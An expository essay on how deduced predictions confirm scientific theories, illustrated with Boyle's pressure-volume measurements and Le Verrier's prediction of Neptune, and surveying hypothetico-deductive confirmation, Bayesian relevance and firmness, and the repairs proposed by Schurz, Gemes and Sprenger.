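# How deduced predictions confirm theories, and what deduction adds to knowledge

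## What it means to test a theory by deduction

In the philosophy of science, confirmation is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis or theory. Scientists often look for it by deducing what they should observe if the theory is true, then checking whether they observe it. Philosophers disagree about why a successful prediction should count in the theory's favour. They also disagree about how deduction can teach us anything, since in one clear sense its conclusions were already contained in the theory.

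### A prediction from Boyle's law

In *A Defence of the Doctrine* (1662), the natural philosopher Robert Boyle described trapping air in the short, sealed leg of a bent glass tube and compressing it by pouring mercury into the long leg. At the start, the air filled 48 equal spaces on a paper scale and was at atmospheric pressure, enough to hold up a column of mercury 29 1/8 inches high.

Boyle tested whether pressure and volume stand in "reciprocal proportion", a claim now called Boyle's law. If they do, air squeezed into half the space should press twice as hard. At a volume of 24 spaces, the pressure should be 58 1/4 inches of mercury, and Boyle measured 58 13/16. At 12 spaces it should be 116 1/2, and he measured 117 9/16. ChemTeam's *Robert Boyle and His Data* transcribes his table of 25 rows, and the measured and expected pressures differ by less than 1.5 per cent in every row.

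Written out as an argument, the case of the halved volume runs like this:

- H: at constant temperature, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume.
- A: the trapped air filled 48 spaces at a pressure of 29 1/8 inches; it now fills 24; its temperature is the same; no air has leaked in or out.
- E: the pressure of the trapped air is now 58 1/4 inches.

H is the hypothesis being tested. E is the prediction, an observable consequence that counts as a prediction even if the fact was already known. A is the auxiliary hypothesis, which covers any other premises the argument needs. Together, H and A entail E, which means that E cannot be false if H and A are both true. An argument whose premises entail its conclusion is a valid deduction.

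H alone would not have been enough. The philosophers Earman and Salmon, who use a gas in a cylinder with a piston as their own first example, point out that nobody can deduce any observation from Boyle's law by itself. Someone has to supply the starting volume and pressure, and has to assume that the thermometer and the pressure gauge are reliable. (They list the starting conditions separately from the auxiliary hypotheses. Both do the same job in the deduction, so one letter can cover them.)

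Boyle knew that such assumptions could go wrong. In a companion experiment he let an inch of air expand instead of compressing it, and when its volume had doubled, the pressure differed from the expected figure by more than he liked. He plunged the pipe back into the mercury, found that the air now took up about a sixteenth of an inch more than before, and guessed that small bubbles had escaped into it from the mercury. Misprints can also make a good prediction look wrong. Giunta (2003) noted in *Boyle's Law* that the column of total pressures has 87 14/16 where it should have 87 4/16, which makes the prediction look half an inch out.

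Taken strictly, E was false, because the law and the starting figures entail 58 1/4 inches and Boyle measured 58 13/16. He checked a looser prediction, that the reading would differ from 58 1/4 by no more than the error he could expect from his tube and scales. This looser prediction adds one more assumption to A.

### Deduction and induction

If the readings had been wildly off, at least one of the premises would have been false, because true premises cannot entail a false conclusion. Accurate readings don't guarantee that the premises are true, since a valid argument can reach a true conclusion from a false premise. For example, the argument "Every planet has rings; Saturn is a planet; therefore Saturn has rings" is valid and its conclusion is true, but its first premise is false. Inferring from Saturn's rings that every planet has rings commits a fallacy that logicians call affirming the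 consequent, and an argument from evidence E back to hypothesis H has the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Confirmation* (2013) repeats an old joke, usually credited to the American philosopher Morris Raphael Cohen, that logic textbooks have two parts, and the second part, on induction, endorses the fallacies that the first part exposes.

Induction is reasoning in which the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. For centuries every swan that Europeans had seen was white, and they concluded that all swans are white. Then they saw the black swans of Australia. Their conclusion was false even though their observations were all correct, which cannot happen in a valid deduction.

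Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates the difference with an urn. Suppose someone draws balls from it and finds that all the black ones taste of licorice. The conclusion that every black ball in the urn tastes of licorice goes beyond the evidence, since it covers balls that nobody has tasted, and it could be wrong if someone has dropped a black marble into the urn. Adding the premise that any two balls of the same colour in this urn have the same flavour makes the argument a valid deduction. The conclusion then no longer goes beyond the premises, but all the risk has moved into the new premise, for which the reasoner has no better warrant than before. On Salmon's account, deduction never leads from truth to falsehood, but it also never extends what the premises already contain.

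The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume concluded from this that induction cannot be justified. A deductive justification would have to turn induction into deduction, so none can succeed. An appeal to induction's good record is itself an induction, so it is circular. Salmon compares it to a crystal gazer looking into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing works. Most people who work on confirmation leave Hume's doubt unanswered and study a narrower problem. They assume that evidence can support a hypothesis without entailing it, and try to work out which evidence supports which hypotheses, and by how much.

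### Conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

The usual scale for measuring how much evidence E supports a hypothesis H is probability. The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H|E), is the probability of H if E is true. Karl Popper gives the example of a fair die. The probability that the next throw gives a six is 1/6. Given that the throw gives an even number, only three faces are possible, so the probability of a six rises to 1/3 and the probability of not throwing a six falls from 5/6 to 2/3.

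Bayes' theorem connects the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, its prior probability, with its probability afterwards, its posterior probability:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is its prior probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. For the die, this is 1/6 times 1, divided by 1/2, which again gives 1/3. According to Joyce (2003), in *Bayes' theorem*, the central insight is that data confirm a hypothesis when its truth makes them probable. The hypothesis must also make the data more probable than they are overall, which is why the formula divides by P(E). A patient with measles very probably has two ears, but having two ears is no evidence of measles, because nearly all patients have them.

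Patrick Maher's *Confirmation Theory* (2005) distinguishes two kinds of probability using a coin that has either heads on both sides or tails on both, though nobody has said which. The physical probability that it will land heads depends on how the coin is made, so it must be either 0 or 1. The inductive probability depends on the available information, and 1/2 is a good answer. Only inductive probability suits theories, because a theory such as Boyle's law is either true or false, and there is no long run of trials in which it comes out true some fraction of the time. Many philosophers would say instead that the probability of a theory is just somebody's degree of belief in it. Maher disagrees, because a person who is challenged for calling a theory probable has to cite evidence, and proving that they sincerely and strongly believe it would not answer the challenge. Bayes' theorem holds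 whether a theory's probability is inductive or a degree of belief.

### Made more probable, or made probable

In medical testing, the prior probability of a disease, the accuracy of the test and the posterior probability can differ widely. Gerd Gigerenzer's *What are natural frequencies?* (2011) poses a problem about breast cancer screening. In some region, 1% of women have the disease. A woman who has it has a 90% probability of testing positive, and a woman who does not has a 9% probability of testing positive. If a woman tests positive, what is the probability that she has cancer?

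Suppose that ten of 1,000 women have cancer and nine of those ten test positive. The test also comes back positive for 9% of women without cancer, which is about 89 of the other 990. So about 98 women test positive, and nine of them, or 9.2%, have cancer. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer: 0.01 × 0.9, divided by the overall probability of a positive result, about 0.098.

Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists this question at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent answered between 80% and 90%, which is roughly the probability of a positive result given cancer, not of cancer given a positive result. Another 19% said 1%, which was the probability of cancer before the test. By the end of the session, in which they learned to count women in this way, 87% could work out the answer.

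The positive result confirms that the woman has cancer in one sense, because it raises the probability ninefold, but not in another, because she very probably does not have the disease. The first sense is called relevance confirmation, which E gives H when P(H|E) is greater than P(H). The second is called firmness, which is how probable H is once E is taken into account. In this sense, E confirms H only if P(H|E) is above some threshold, which is never lower than one half. The test lowers the probability that the woman is healthy from 99% to about 91%, but that hypothesis remains firm.

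Pieces of evidence that each raise a hypothesis's probability can together make it probable. If the woman took another test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors were independent, a second positive result would raise the probability of cancer to just over 50%. But repeated successes don't guarantee this. Salmon points out in *Confirmation and Relevance* that a hypothesis might in principle become slightly more probable with each success, while its probability approached 1/4 and never exceeded it.

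Salmon's paper largely documents how able people have confused the two senses of "confirm". Rudolf Carnap, who supplied the word "firmness", admitted in 1962 that his 1950 book had not kept them apart. Popper had complained of the confusion, but he made the same mistake when he used the die example to accuse Carnap of a contradiction. Learning that the roll was even supports "six" and undermines "not six", yet "not six" remains more probable. This sounds absurd only if "supports" means "makes probable" rather than "makes more probable than before".

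The two senses also obey different rules. If H is firm, so is everything that H entails, since a consequence is always at least as probable as the statement it follows from. Relevance confirmation does not follow this rule, because evidence can raise the probability of a theory while lowering the probability of something the theory entails. With a fair die, for example, throwing a six entails throwing "a six or an odd number". Learning that the throw was even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, but lowers the probability of "a six or an odd number" from 2/3 to 1/3.

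Ordinary speech does not settle which sense of "confirm" is correct. Salmon thinks that people who say a test confirmed a hypothesis usually mean that it added support. Maher thinks the everyday word means neither raising a hypothesis's probability nor making it high. If a fair coin lands heads on its first toss, it becomes more probable that the coin will land heads a thousand times in a row, but nobody would call that hypothesis confirmed. Nor does anybody say that rain confirms that triangles have three sides, although that claim has the highest possible probability whether or not it rains. Boyle might have meant either sense when he wrote that his first trial served to "confirm our hypothesis". Relevance, or raising the probability, is the sense that fits a single successful prediction, since one result seldom makes a general law probable by itself.

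### Two questions

Boyle's law covers every gas, everywhere, at all times, but his table covers only one parcel of air on one staircase, so it is unclear why the readings should support the whole law. Deduction establishes only that if the law and the auxiliaries are true, the readings will be as predicted. The readings could match the prediction even if the law failed for every other gas. Earman and Salmon allow that one successful test gives the law a tiny bit of inductive support, and they ask for further tests at other pressures, at other temperatures and with other gases. But the same worry applies to each of those tests. In this case the failure is more than a logical possibility. The law does not hold near the temperatures and pressures at which a gas condenses, and none of Boyle's 25 rows shows this.

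The second question is how deducing a consequence can tell anyone anything that accepting the theory did not. The pressure that Boyle's law requires is 1,398 (48 spaces times 29 1/8 inches) divided by the number of spaces the air now fills. Anyone who accepted the law and the starting figures had already accepted, in effect, the whole column of predictions. Yet Boyle still had to do the division to find that the prediction for 23 spaces was 60 18/23 inches. Salmon replies that the conclusion may surprise the person who draws it but cannot add to the content of the premises. If deduction does no more than that, it is hard to see why mathematicians who prove a theorem from familiar axioms seem to have found something out. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called a version of this difficulty the scandal of deduction. Michael Dummett raised a similar difficulty in an essay on the justification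 of deduction. Pinto (2001) explains in *The Justification of Deduction* that Dummett asked for an account of the rules of inference that shows them to be fruitful as well as valid. A fruitful rule lets a person who knows the premises but not the conclusion come to know the conclusion.

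## How a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses yield a prediction

Boyle's prediction required one division and a few assumptions about a glass tube. Predicting where a planet will appear requires the same kind of argument with many more premises, which fall roughly into four groups. Laws are the general claims of a theory. Initial conditions describe one system at one time, such as where a planet is and how fast it is moving. Auxiliary hypotheses, in a narrow sense, are further claims about the system, for example that no other body is near enough to matter. A theory of the instruments connects the quantities in the laws with what someone will see through a telescope or read off a dial. Together these premises entail an observation report, a statement that a certain observer will see a certain thing at a certain time.

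The premises all play the same logical role, so any of them can serve as H, with the rest making up A. An astronomer who doubts Newton's law of gravitation can make the law H, while one who trusts it can use the same argument to test an estimate of Saturn's mass.

### Uranus and the discovery of Neptune

According to Newton, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His laws of motion then give the change in velocity that a force produces. None of this is about Uranus in particular. To calculate where Uranus should appear, astronomers had to add:

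- the masses and orbits of the other bodies that pull on it, mainly the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn;
- the size, shape and orientation of its own orbit, and its place in that orbit on some date;
- the assumption that nothing else pushes or pulls on it noticeably;
- approximations, because nobody has a usable exact solution for several bodies that all attract one another;
- the position of the Earth, from which they were looking;
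- corrections for the bending of light in the atmosphere and for errors in clocks and telescopes.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times, beginning in 1690, and taken it for a star. The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard could not find one orbit that fitted both the old sightings and the new ones, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, so he based his 1821 tables on the new ones alone. MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets* quotes his remark that the trouble might lie in the old observations or in "some foreign and unperceived cause". The tables soon failed for new observations too. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how the gap between the calculated and observed positions almost disappeared around 1830 but was larger than ever by the 1840s. It was of the order of 100 seconds of arc, about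 a twentieth of the width of the full Moon.

Urbain Le Verrier, a French specialist in planetary orbits, took up the problem in the summer of 1845. He began by checking astronomers' existing premises. As Laskar (2017) recounts in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, he recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, recomputed the old positions from the original records, and selected 262 of the newer observations. The better calculation noticeably reduced the gap for 1845, but it was still much larger than the errors of observation.

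So at least one premise was false. Astronomers had suggested that a thin medium filling space was slowing Uranus, that it had a large unseen moon, that a comet had hit it, or that Newton's law failed so far from the Sun. George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, favoured the last idea. Le Verrier rejected the first three and would consider changing the law of gravitation only as a last resort. Instead, he added a planet beyond Uranus to the list of bodies.

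Astronomers normally calculated a planet's pull on its neighbours from its mass and orbit, but Le Verrier had to work backwards. In June 1846 he assumed that the unknown planet moved in the ecliptic, the plane of the Earth's orbit, at twice the distance of Uranus. He took the distance from Bode's law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets. He then looked for the planet that would best account for the leftover deviations. At the same time he had to correct the orbit of Uranus, because Bouvard had fitted it to positions that the unknown planet had already disturbed. He calculated that the unknown planet's longitude, its angle around the ecliptic as seen from the Sun, would be about 325° on 1 January 1847, and he thought this might be wrong by 10°.

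By 31 August he had calculated a complete orbit, no longer fixing the planet's distance in advance. In this orbit, the planet's mean distance from the Sun was 36.154 times the Earth's, its period was 217 years, and its longitude on 1 January would be 326°32′. It should look like a disc 3.3 seconds of arc wide, which a good telescope could show. With this planet included, the calculated positions of Uranus agreed with the observed ones to within a few seconds of arc.

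The argument can be set out as before:

- H: Newton's laws of motion and gravitation.
- A: astronomers recorded the positions of Uranus from 1690 to 1845 correctly, within known errors; apart from the known bodies, a single planet in the ecliptic accounts for its deviations; the approximations are good enough; telescopes and star charts are reliable.
- E: in late September 1846, an observer with a good telescope will find a planet near the calculated place.

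A contains the positions of Uranus but not the position of the new planet. If it had contained the new planet's orbit, A alone would have entailed E, and finding the planet would not have tested Newton's laws.

Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on 23 September and searched that night. Galle looked for a disc but did not find one. Heinrich d'Arrest, a student who had joined him, suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart. They soon found a fairly bright star that was missing from the chart, and by the next night it had moved.

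Le Verrier put the planet's actual longitude on 1 January at 327°24′, so his prediction was out by 52 minutes of arc. Krajnović gives positions for the night of the discovery, 325°58′ predicted and 326°57′ actual, which differ by 59 minutes. Either way the error was just under one degree, or about two widths of the full Moon. The 52-minute figure is inexact because Galle could measure only the planet's direction from the Earth, and converting that into a longitude as seen from the Sun requires the planet's distance. Nobody had measured that distance yet, so Le Verrier used the one his own theory gave.

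A similar prediction had already failed to produce a discovery in Cambridge. John Couch Adams, a mathematician there, had independently calculated where an unknown planet should be, and James Challis, who ran the university observatory, began looking for it on 29 July 1846. Challis says in *Account of Observations at the Cambridge Observatory* that he used Adams's table of the planet's expected places in the sky, which assumed that it moved in the ecliptic. Airy had advised him to sweep a strip 30° long and 10° wide three times, which would take about 300 hours. Challis planned to compare the sweeps to find any star that had moved. He recorded the planet on 4 and 12 August, but when he compared the list for 12 August with an earlier one, he stopped at star number 39, and the planet was number 49. He had not known that the Berlin chart existed.

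### Can a hypothesis entail an observation by itself?

*A Paradox Concerning Science and Knowledge* (Cuonzo, 2006) quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem's claim that experiments in physics never test "an isolated hypothesis", because the result always bears on several hypotheses together. Part of the reason is the vocabulary of physical laws. Newton's law of gravitation is about force, mass and distance, while an astronomer's report might be about spots on a telescopic image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two such statements share only logical words such as "all" and "not", so neither can entail or contradict the other, except in trivial cases such as when one of them contradicts itself. Some further premise has to contain both kinds of word, for example that a planet reflects sunlight and that this telescope turns the light into a spot at a certain place.

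Duhem's claim works less well for a generalisation such as "all ravens are black". Applied to a particular bird, it entails only that if the bird is a raven, it is black. To predict that the bird is black, we must add that it is a raven, but we can check that by looking, without any theory of instruments. The generalisation also entails, on its own, that there is no white raven in the cage by the window. People can observe this, so not every hypothesis needs auxiliaries to entail an observable consequence.

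A defender of Duhem could reply that recognising a white raven also takes assumptions, such as that the light is good and that nobody has painted the bird. But those assumptions are reasons for trusting the report that the bird is a white raven, and the deduction that there is no such bird in the cage does not use them. Cuonzo's example of the hypothesis that the Earth is a cube mixes the two kinds of assumption. If the Earth were a cube, its shadow on the Moon during an eclipse should have straight edges. To deduce that, an astronomer needs the premise that light does not turn the shadows of cubes into circles. The premise that the instruments work is needed only to deduce what an observer will report. Cuonzo also lists the assumption that we are not brains in vats, which matters for trusting any observation but is not used to calculate a shadow.

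Duhem went further and held that a test in physics involves the whole of science. Le Verrier's work on Uranus suggests that this is too strong, because it needed mechanics, optics, accurate clocks and a century and a half of records, but no chemistry. His result would have been the same whatever Uranus was made of. Even if physical laws need only some auxiliaries to entail anything observable, a failed prediction still leaves open which premise is to blame.

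### Provisos, approximations and probabilities

The step from theory to prediction is a valid deduction provided that A contains every assumption it needs, but often nobody has written one of them down. In 1988 the philosopher Carl Hempel drew attention to what he called provisos, assumptions that nothing is at work except the factors already listed. In one of his examples, a physicist expects that breaking a bar magnet in two will produce two smaller magnets, but if the magnet is broken at a high temperature, the pieces may not be magnetic at all.

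The premises do not entail the prediction until the proviso is added, and the proviso is hard to state. Wording it as "Nothing stops the pieces from being magnets" makes the prediction nearly empty, because it then amounts to "the pieces will be magnets unless something stops them." A list of everything that might interfere would have no obvious end, and it would include things, such as heat, that a simple theory of magnets leaves out.

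For Uranus the proviso is easier to state: the total force on the planet is the sum of the gravitational pulls of the Sun, Jupiter, Saturn and the other known bodies. Adding this definite claim makes the deduction valid. But the law of gravitation gives only the gravitational force between the bodies on the list. It doesn't imply that the list is complete or that no other force is acting, and in Bouvard's time the list was incomplete. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found such a planet.

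Approximations raise a different problem, because scientists often know that they are false. The philosopher Corey Dethier's example, in *How to do things with theory*, is the formula for finding the acceleration due to gravity, a, from a pendulum's length l and its period T:

a = 4π²l / T²

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, investigators used pendulums to test Newton's theory of gravity against that of the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens. The two theories implied different shapes for the Earth, and therefore different changes in surface gravity from place to place. Travellers could measure these changes by finding how long a pendulum had to be at each place for one swing to take one second. This length is a little over 99 centimetres.

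The formula is false because it leaves out the width of the swing, and wide swings take longer. A pendulum that swings 10° to each side has a period about 0.2 per cent longer than the formula gives, which makes gravity look about 0.4 per cent too weak. Gravity is only about 0.5 per cent stronger at the poles than at the equator, so an error of that size could have hidden most of the difference. Huygens therefore told his experimenters to keep the swings small.

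A deduction from the formula as it stands is valid but has a false premise, so it doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true. We can fix this by replacing the formula with a claim about its accuracy, such as that it gives the period to within 0.01 per cent for swings of less than 2° to each side. That premise is true, the deduction from it is valid, and the prediction is now a narrow range instead of a single number.

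But scientists do not always know how large the error is. Some years before he worked on Neptune, Le Verrier studied how the planets' orbits change over very long periods, using a series of terms that he expected to keep shrinking. Laskar gives the figures for Jupiter, whose orbit slowly turns. Le Verrier first calculated the main rate of turning as 22.43 seconds of arc a year. Adding the next group of terms changed this by only 0.32, so he concluded that further terms would matter even less. In 1897 the astronomer George Hill included effects of a kind that Le Verrier had neglected and got 27.73. The modern value is 28.25. Le Verrier's belief that he had left out nothing large was an auxiliary hypothesis, and it was false.

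Some theories do not entail what will happen even when every premise is exact. Cuonzo considers the hypothesis that coffee causes cancer. If researchers compare coffee drinkers with otherwise similar people who do not drink it, the hypothesis makes it likely that they will find more cancer among the drinkers. It does not entail that result, because the two groups could have equal rates by chance. It also does not entail how likely the result is without an assumption about how much coffee raises the risk.

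Suppose that a gene has two variants, and that 90 per cent of the copies in a population are of one kind and 10 per cent of the other. Each person has two copies, one from each parent. If people pair at random and neither variant affects survival, then under the Hardy-Weinberg model of population genetics, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the next generation will have one copy of each. Among 1,000 people chosen at random, the expected number is 180, and the probability is about 95 per cent that the number will be between 156 and 204. This probability can be deduced from the hypothesis H and the auxiliary hypotheses A, but they do not entail that the number will be in that range. An account of testing that requires H and A to entail the evidence E therefore does not cover such cases as it stands. Bayes' theorem does, since it requires only the probability of E given H and A.

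### Auxiliaries as tools

Dethier thinks that cases like these count against the usual view that auxiliaries are premises that have to be true for a test to succeed. He compares them to instruments, which only have to be reliable for a particular job. A thermometer that would melt on the surface of the Sun can still show whether it is freezing outside. Similarly, the pendulum formula converts a length of string into an acceleration, and it only has to do so accurately enough for small swings on the Earth.

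His other main example is testing whether it is an advantage to have one copy of each variant of a gene, as it is with the sickle-cell gene. Biologists compare the number of people who have both variants with the number that the Hardy-Weinberg model predicts. The model assumes that no variant is an advantage, so if the hypothesis is true, the model is false of that population. Dethier argues that this is not a defect, because the model serves as a control group and the gap between the predicted and observed numbers is the evidence.

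One reply is to put the true premises back. In the genetic case, the premise would be that if there were no advantage, the numbers would be close to the model's. For the pendulum, it would be that the formula is accurate for small swings. With these premises, the argument is again a deduction, or at least the deduction of a probability. Dethier can accept this, since a claim about reliability is itself true or false. His account still helps explain what scientists have to check. Showing that a formula works for small swings on the Earth takes far less evidence than showing that it is true everywhere, and does not require anything like the whole of science.

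Le Verrier's calculated orbit was good enough to find Neptune in 1846, but fifty years later it would have been wrong about the planet's position by more than 20 degrees. He gave the planet a mean distance from the Sun of 36 times the Earth's, and insisted that it could not be below 35. Neptune's is 30, and it takes 165 years to go round the Sun, not the 217 he calculated. Neptune disturbed Uranus most when the two were close together, around 1822, so Le Verrier could infer a good deal about its direction in those years even with the distance wrong. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce was therefore unfair to call the discovery a happy accident when the errors in the orbit became clear.

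## Confirmation as the success of a deduced prediction

On the simplest account, finding Neptune supported Newton's laws because the laws and Le Verrier's auxiliary hypotheses together entailed that Galle would find a planet near the calculated place, and he found one. Philosophers call this hypothetico-deductive confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the exact definition in symbols. In words, E confirms H relative to A when three conditions hold:

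- H and A are consistent, meaning that both could be true;
- H and A together entail E;
- A alone does not entail E.

E disconfirms H relative to A when H and A are consistent and together entail that E is false, but A alone does not. Evidence that neither confirms nor disconfirms H is neutral. If the definition of confirmation allowed A alone to entail E, any fact already listed in A would confirm every hypothesis consistent with A.

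Seeing a black swan proves that black swans exist, but this definition counts the sighting as neutral, because "black swans exist" does not entail that this particular bird is a black swan. The same sighting disconfirms "no swan is black", so the definition has the odd result that we could refute the claim that there are no black swans without confirming that there are any.

Suppose instead that we know a bird is a swan and then see that it is white. The sighting confirms "all swans are white", from which we could have deduced the bird's colour. But "the next swan will be white" entails nothing about this bird, so neither this sighting nor a million like it would confirm that prediction. This is a serious gap in this account, because people usually want evidence for a generalisation so that they can rely on it in new cases.

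An obvious remedy is to add a rule that holds for firmness, that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything it entails. The white swan would then confirm "all swans are white" and so also the claim about the next swan. But adding this rule to the simple definition makes almost everything confirm almost everything else, because of how the definition handles irrelevant claims.

### Confirmation without relevance

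Any claim E confirms any claim H relative to the auxiliary "if H then E", provided that H and E could be true together and could also be false together. H and the auxiliary together entail E, but the auxiliary alone does not, because it is also true when H and E are both false. For example, Boyle's reading of 58 13/16 inches confirms that the Moon is made of green cheese, relative to the auxiliary "if the Moon is made of green cheese, Boyle's reading was 58 13/16 inches".

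This auxiliary counts as true, because logicians treat "if H then E" as true whenever E is true, and Boyle's reading makes E true. The problem is that our only reasons to believe the auxiliary are the reading itself and our conviction that the Moon is not cheese.

In the dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles, wave theorists deduced many facts from their theory, including the way light spreads around obstacles. Many particle theorists responded by changing their other assumptions until they could deduce the same facts. If a theory is confirmed whenever a fact deduced from it proves true, both theories were equally confirmed. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the particle theorists were plainly repairing weaknesses in their theory and did not claim the facts as successes. Duhem concluded that logic is not the only rule for judging theories.

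If confirmation is the success of a deduced prediction, evidence can also confirm a hypothesis with an irrelevant claim added to it. If H and A entail E, then H, A and any further claim C also entail E, because adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. So if E confirms H, it also confirms "H and C" for any C that is consistent with H and A. *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* (Sprenger 2020) gives the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight. Observations during the 1919 eclipse confirmed the theory, and by this argument they also confirmed "general relativity is true and the Moon consists of green cheese".

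The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers thought we could accept this result. The eclipse does not confirm the claim about cheese by itself, so we can still say which part of the conjunction it supports. But his reply works only if we give up the rule that would have extended confirmation to the next swan, that evidence for a claim also confirms whatever the claim entails. Under that rule, any E would confirm any C that it neither entails nor rules out, so a white swan would confirm that the Moon is made of cheese. "E and C" entails E, so E confirms "E and C". But "E and C" also entails C, so by the rule E confirms C.

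A third difficulty comes from weakening the evidence. If H and A entail E, they also entail "E or F" for any F. Provided that A alone does not entail "E or F", this weaker statement confirms H. Suppose H is Boyle's law, E is "the pressure was as predicted" and F is "this raven is black". Someone who has seen that the raven is black knows that "E or F" is true, so they would have evidence for Boyle's law without anyone measuring the pressure.

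In 1980 the American philosopher Clark Glymour called hypothetico-deductivism hopeless in the title of a short paper. According to Waters (1987), in *Relevance Logic Brings Hope to Hypothetico-Deductivism*, Glymour objected that attempts to state the view in classical logic fail to keep the evidence relevant to the theory. By 1992 John Earman was calling the view "very nearly a dead horse". Glymour had allowed that it might still be the most popular account of evidence, and several critics found that his own alternative suffered from similar problems.

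### Requiring the deduction to be relevant

Waters blames classical logic for the problem and proposes stating the view in relevance logic, which requires a connection between the premises of a valid argument and its conclusion. Other philosophers have kept classical logic and tried to specify which of its valid deductions count as tests.

Gerhard Schurz looks for parts of an argument that we could change without affecting its validity. "This ball is red" entails "this ball is red or heavy", but the argument would be just as valid with any other predicate in place of "heavy", so that part of the conclusion is irrelevant. Premises can be irrelevant in the same way. The bending of starlight follows from "general relativity is true and the Moon consists of green cheese", but it would follow equally well with "wet sand" in place of "green cheese". Schurz counts a deduction as a test only if nothing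 in it is irrelevant in this way. Before checking, he breaks the theory and the evidence into their smallest parts, so that nobody can hide an irrelevant claim by rewording it.

This blocks both irrelevant additions, but Gemes (1998), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, found that it has odd results. Schurz wanted the full report "this is a raven and it is black" to confirm "all ravens are black", although the generalisation does not entail that anything is a raven. He therefore suggested that if some evidence confirms a hypothesis, any stronger evidence consistent with the hypothesis does too. Now suppose we see a raven, without noting its colour, and a white shoe. Our report entails "if the shoe is a raven, it is black", because the shoe is not a raven. This conditional follows from "all ravens are black", so the report would confirm the generalisation. But the report also entails "there are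 ravens, and there are things that are not black", which follows from "not all ravens are black", so it would confirm the denial too.

Moving what we already know into A avoids this result but produces another. Let H be "every ball in this urn is red", and suppose we already know that the first ball is red. H alone entails that the second ball is red, so what we know about the first is a premise the deduction doesn't need. Under this definition, then, finding that the second ball is red does not confirm H. Scientists nearly always know more than a particular deduction needs, so a definition with this result would be hard to use.

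Gemes prefers to start from what he calls content parts. Roughly, a content part of a claim is a consequence that contains nothing irrelevant. A consequence qualifies if every way it could be true, specified using only the basic facts on which its truth depends, can be filled out to make the original claim true. "The first ball is red" is a content part of "every ball is red", because it is true only if the first ball is red, and we can fill that out by making the other balls red too. "The first ball is red or heavy" is not a content part, because it could be true of a heavy blue ball, and then not every ball would be red.

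Content parts deal with weakened evidence. To deal with irrelevant additions to a theory, Gemes also divides the theory into what he calls natural axioms. Each axiom must be a content part of the theory, and no content part of one axiom may follow from the others. Evidence then confirms an axiom only if we cannot derive the evidence without it, however we choose the natural axioms. The eclipse prediction follows from general relativity without the added claim about cheese, so it does not confirm that claim.

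The word "natural" matters because an odd choice of axioms can make an idle claim look necessary. Gemes gives an example from a related problem about which statements have empirical content. His theory has two axioms, "The nothing nothings" (a notorious phrase of the philosopher Martin Heidegger) and "If the nothing nothings, then Sydney has a harbour bridge". Deriving the bridge takes both axioms. But the theory can be restated equivalently as "The nothing nothings" and "Sydney has a harbour bridge", and then the first axiom is not needed to derive the bridge. Only the restated version is natural, because the "if" statement could be true even if "The nothing nothings" were false, and so is not a content part of the theory. Gemes also requires the auxiliary A to be a content part of the theory and A taken together, so "if H then E" cannot serve as an auxiliary for H.

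Sprenger (2013) objects in *A Synthesis of Hempelian and Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* that this is complicated and that it is not always clear which axioms are natural. His alternative combines confirmation by predictions with confirmation by instances. Carl Hempel proposed in the 1940s that E confirms a hypothesis when E entails what the hypothesis implies about the objects E mentions. "This is a white swan" entails that if this bird is a swan, it is white, so it confirms that all swans are white. But a green apple confirms on the same grounds that all ravens are black, because an apple is not a raven and so cannot be an exception. This holds even if we already knew it was an apple.

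Hypothetico-deductive confirmation does better here. Suppose we see a grey bird that might be a raven, and a genetic test shows that it is a crow. The hypothesis that all ravens are black, together with the bird's colour, entails that it is not a raven, so the hypothesis has passed a test it might have failed. If we already knew that the bird was a crow, observing its colour would not test the hypothesis.

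Sprenger therefore requires E to be both a prediction and an instance of H. E must be a content part of H and A together. In addition, given A, the claim that H fails for the objects E mentions must be a content part of the claim that E is false. For example, the hypothesis that every ball in the urn is red and hollow predicts that the first ball is red. But the first ball could be red and solid, so the hypothesis could fail for that ball even though the prediction is true. The observation that the ball is red is therefore not a full instance of the hypothesis and does not confirm it.

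That would be too strict for whole theories, because scientists often test different parts of a theory on different things. Sprenger mentions a biologist who can use each cell in a culture for only one experiment. So he breaks a theory into content parts and requires the evidence to contain an instance of each part. If the first ball is red and the second is hollow, the two observations together confirm that every ball is red and hollow. General relativity combined with the claim that the Moon is made of cheese fails this test, since nothing in the eclipse data is an instance of the claim about the Moon.

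Sprenger admits that his definition leaves out some cases that look like confirmation. Claims that something exists, such as the claim about black swans, remain difficult, and so do claims about relations. For example, under his definition, learning that Ann trusts Bob does not confirm the hypothesis that everyone in a village trusts everyone, themselves included. We would also have to learn that Bob trusts Ann and that each of them trusts themselves. Like Gemes, Sprenger thinks a definition should err on the side of excluding too much.

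### Park's counterexamples

Park (2004) argued that Gemes's definition is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Gemes replied to both charges in *Hypothetico-Deductivism* (2005).

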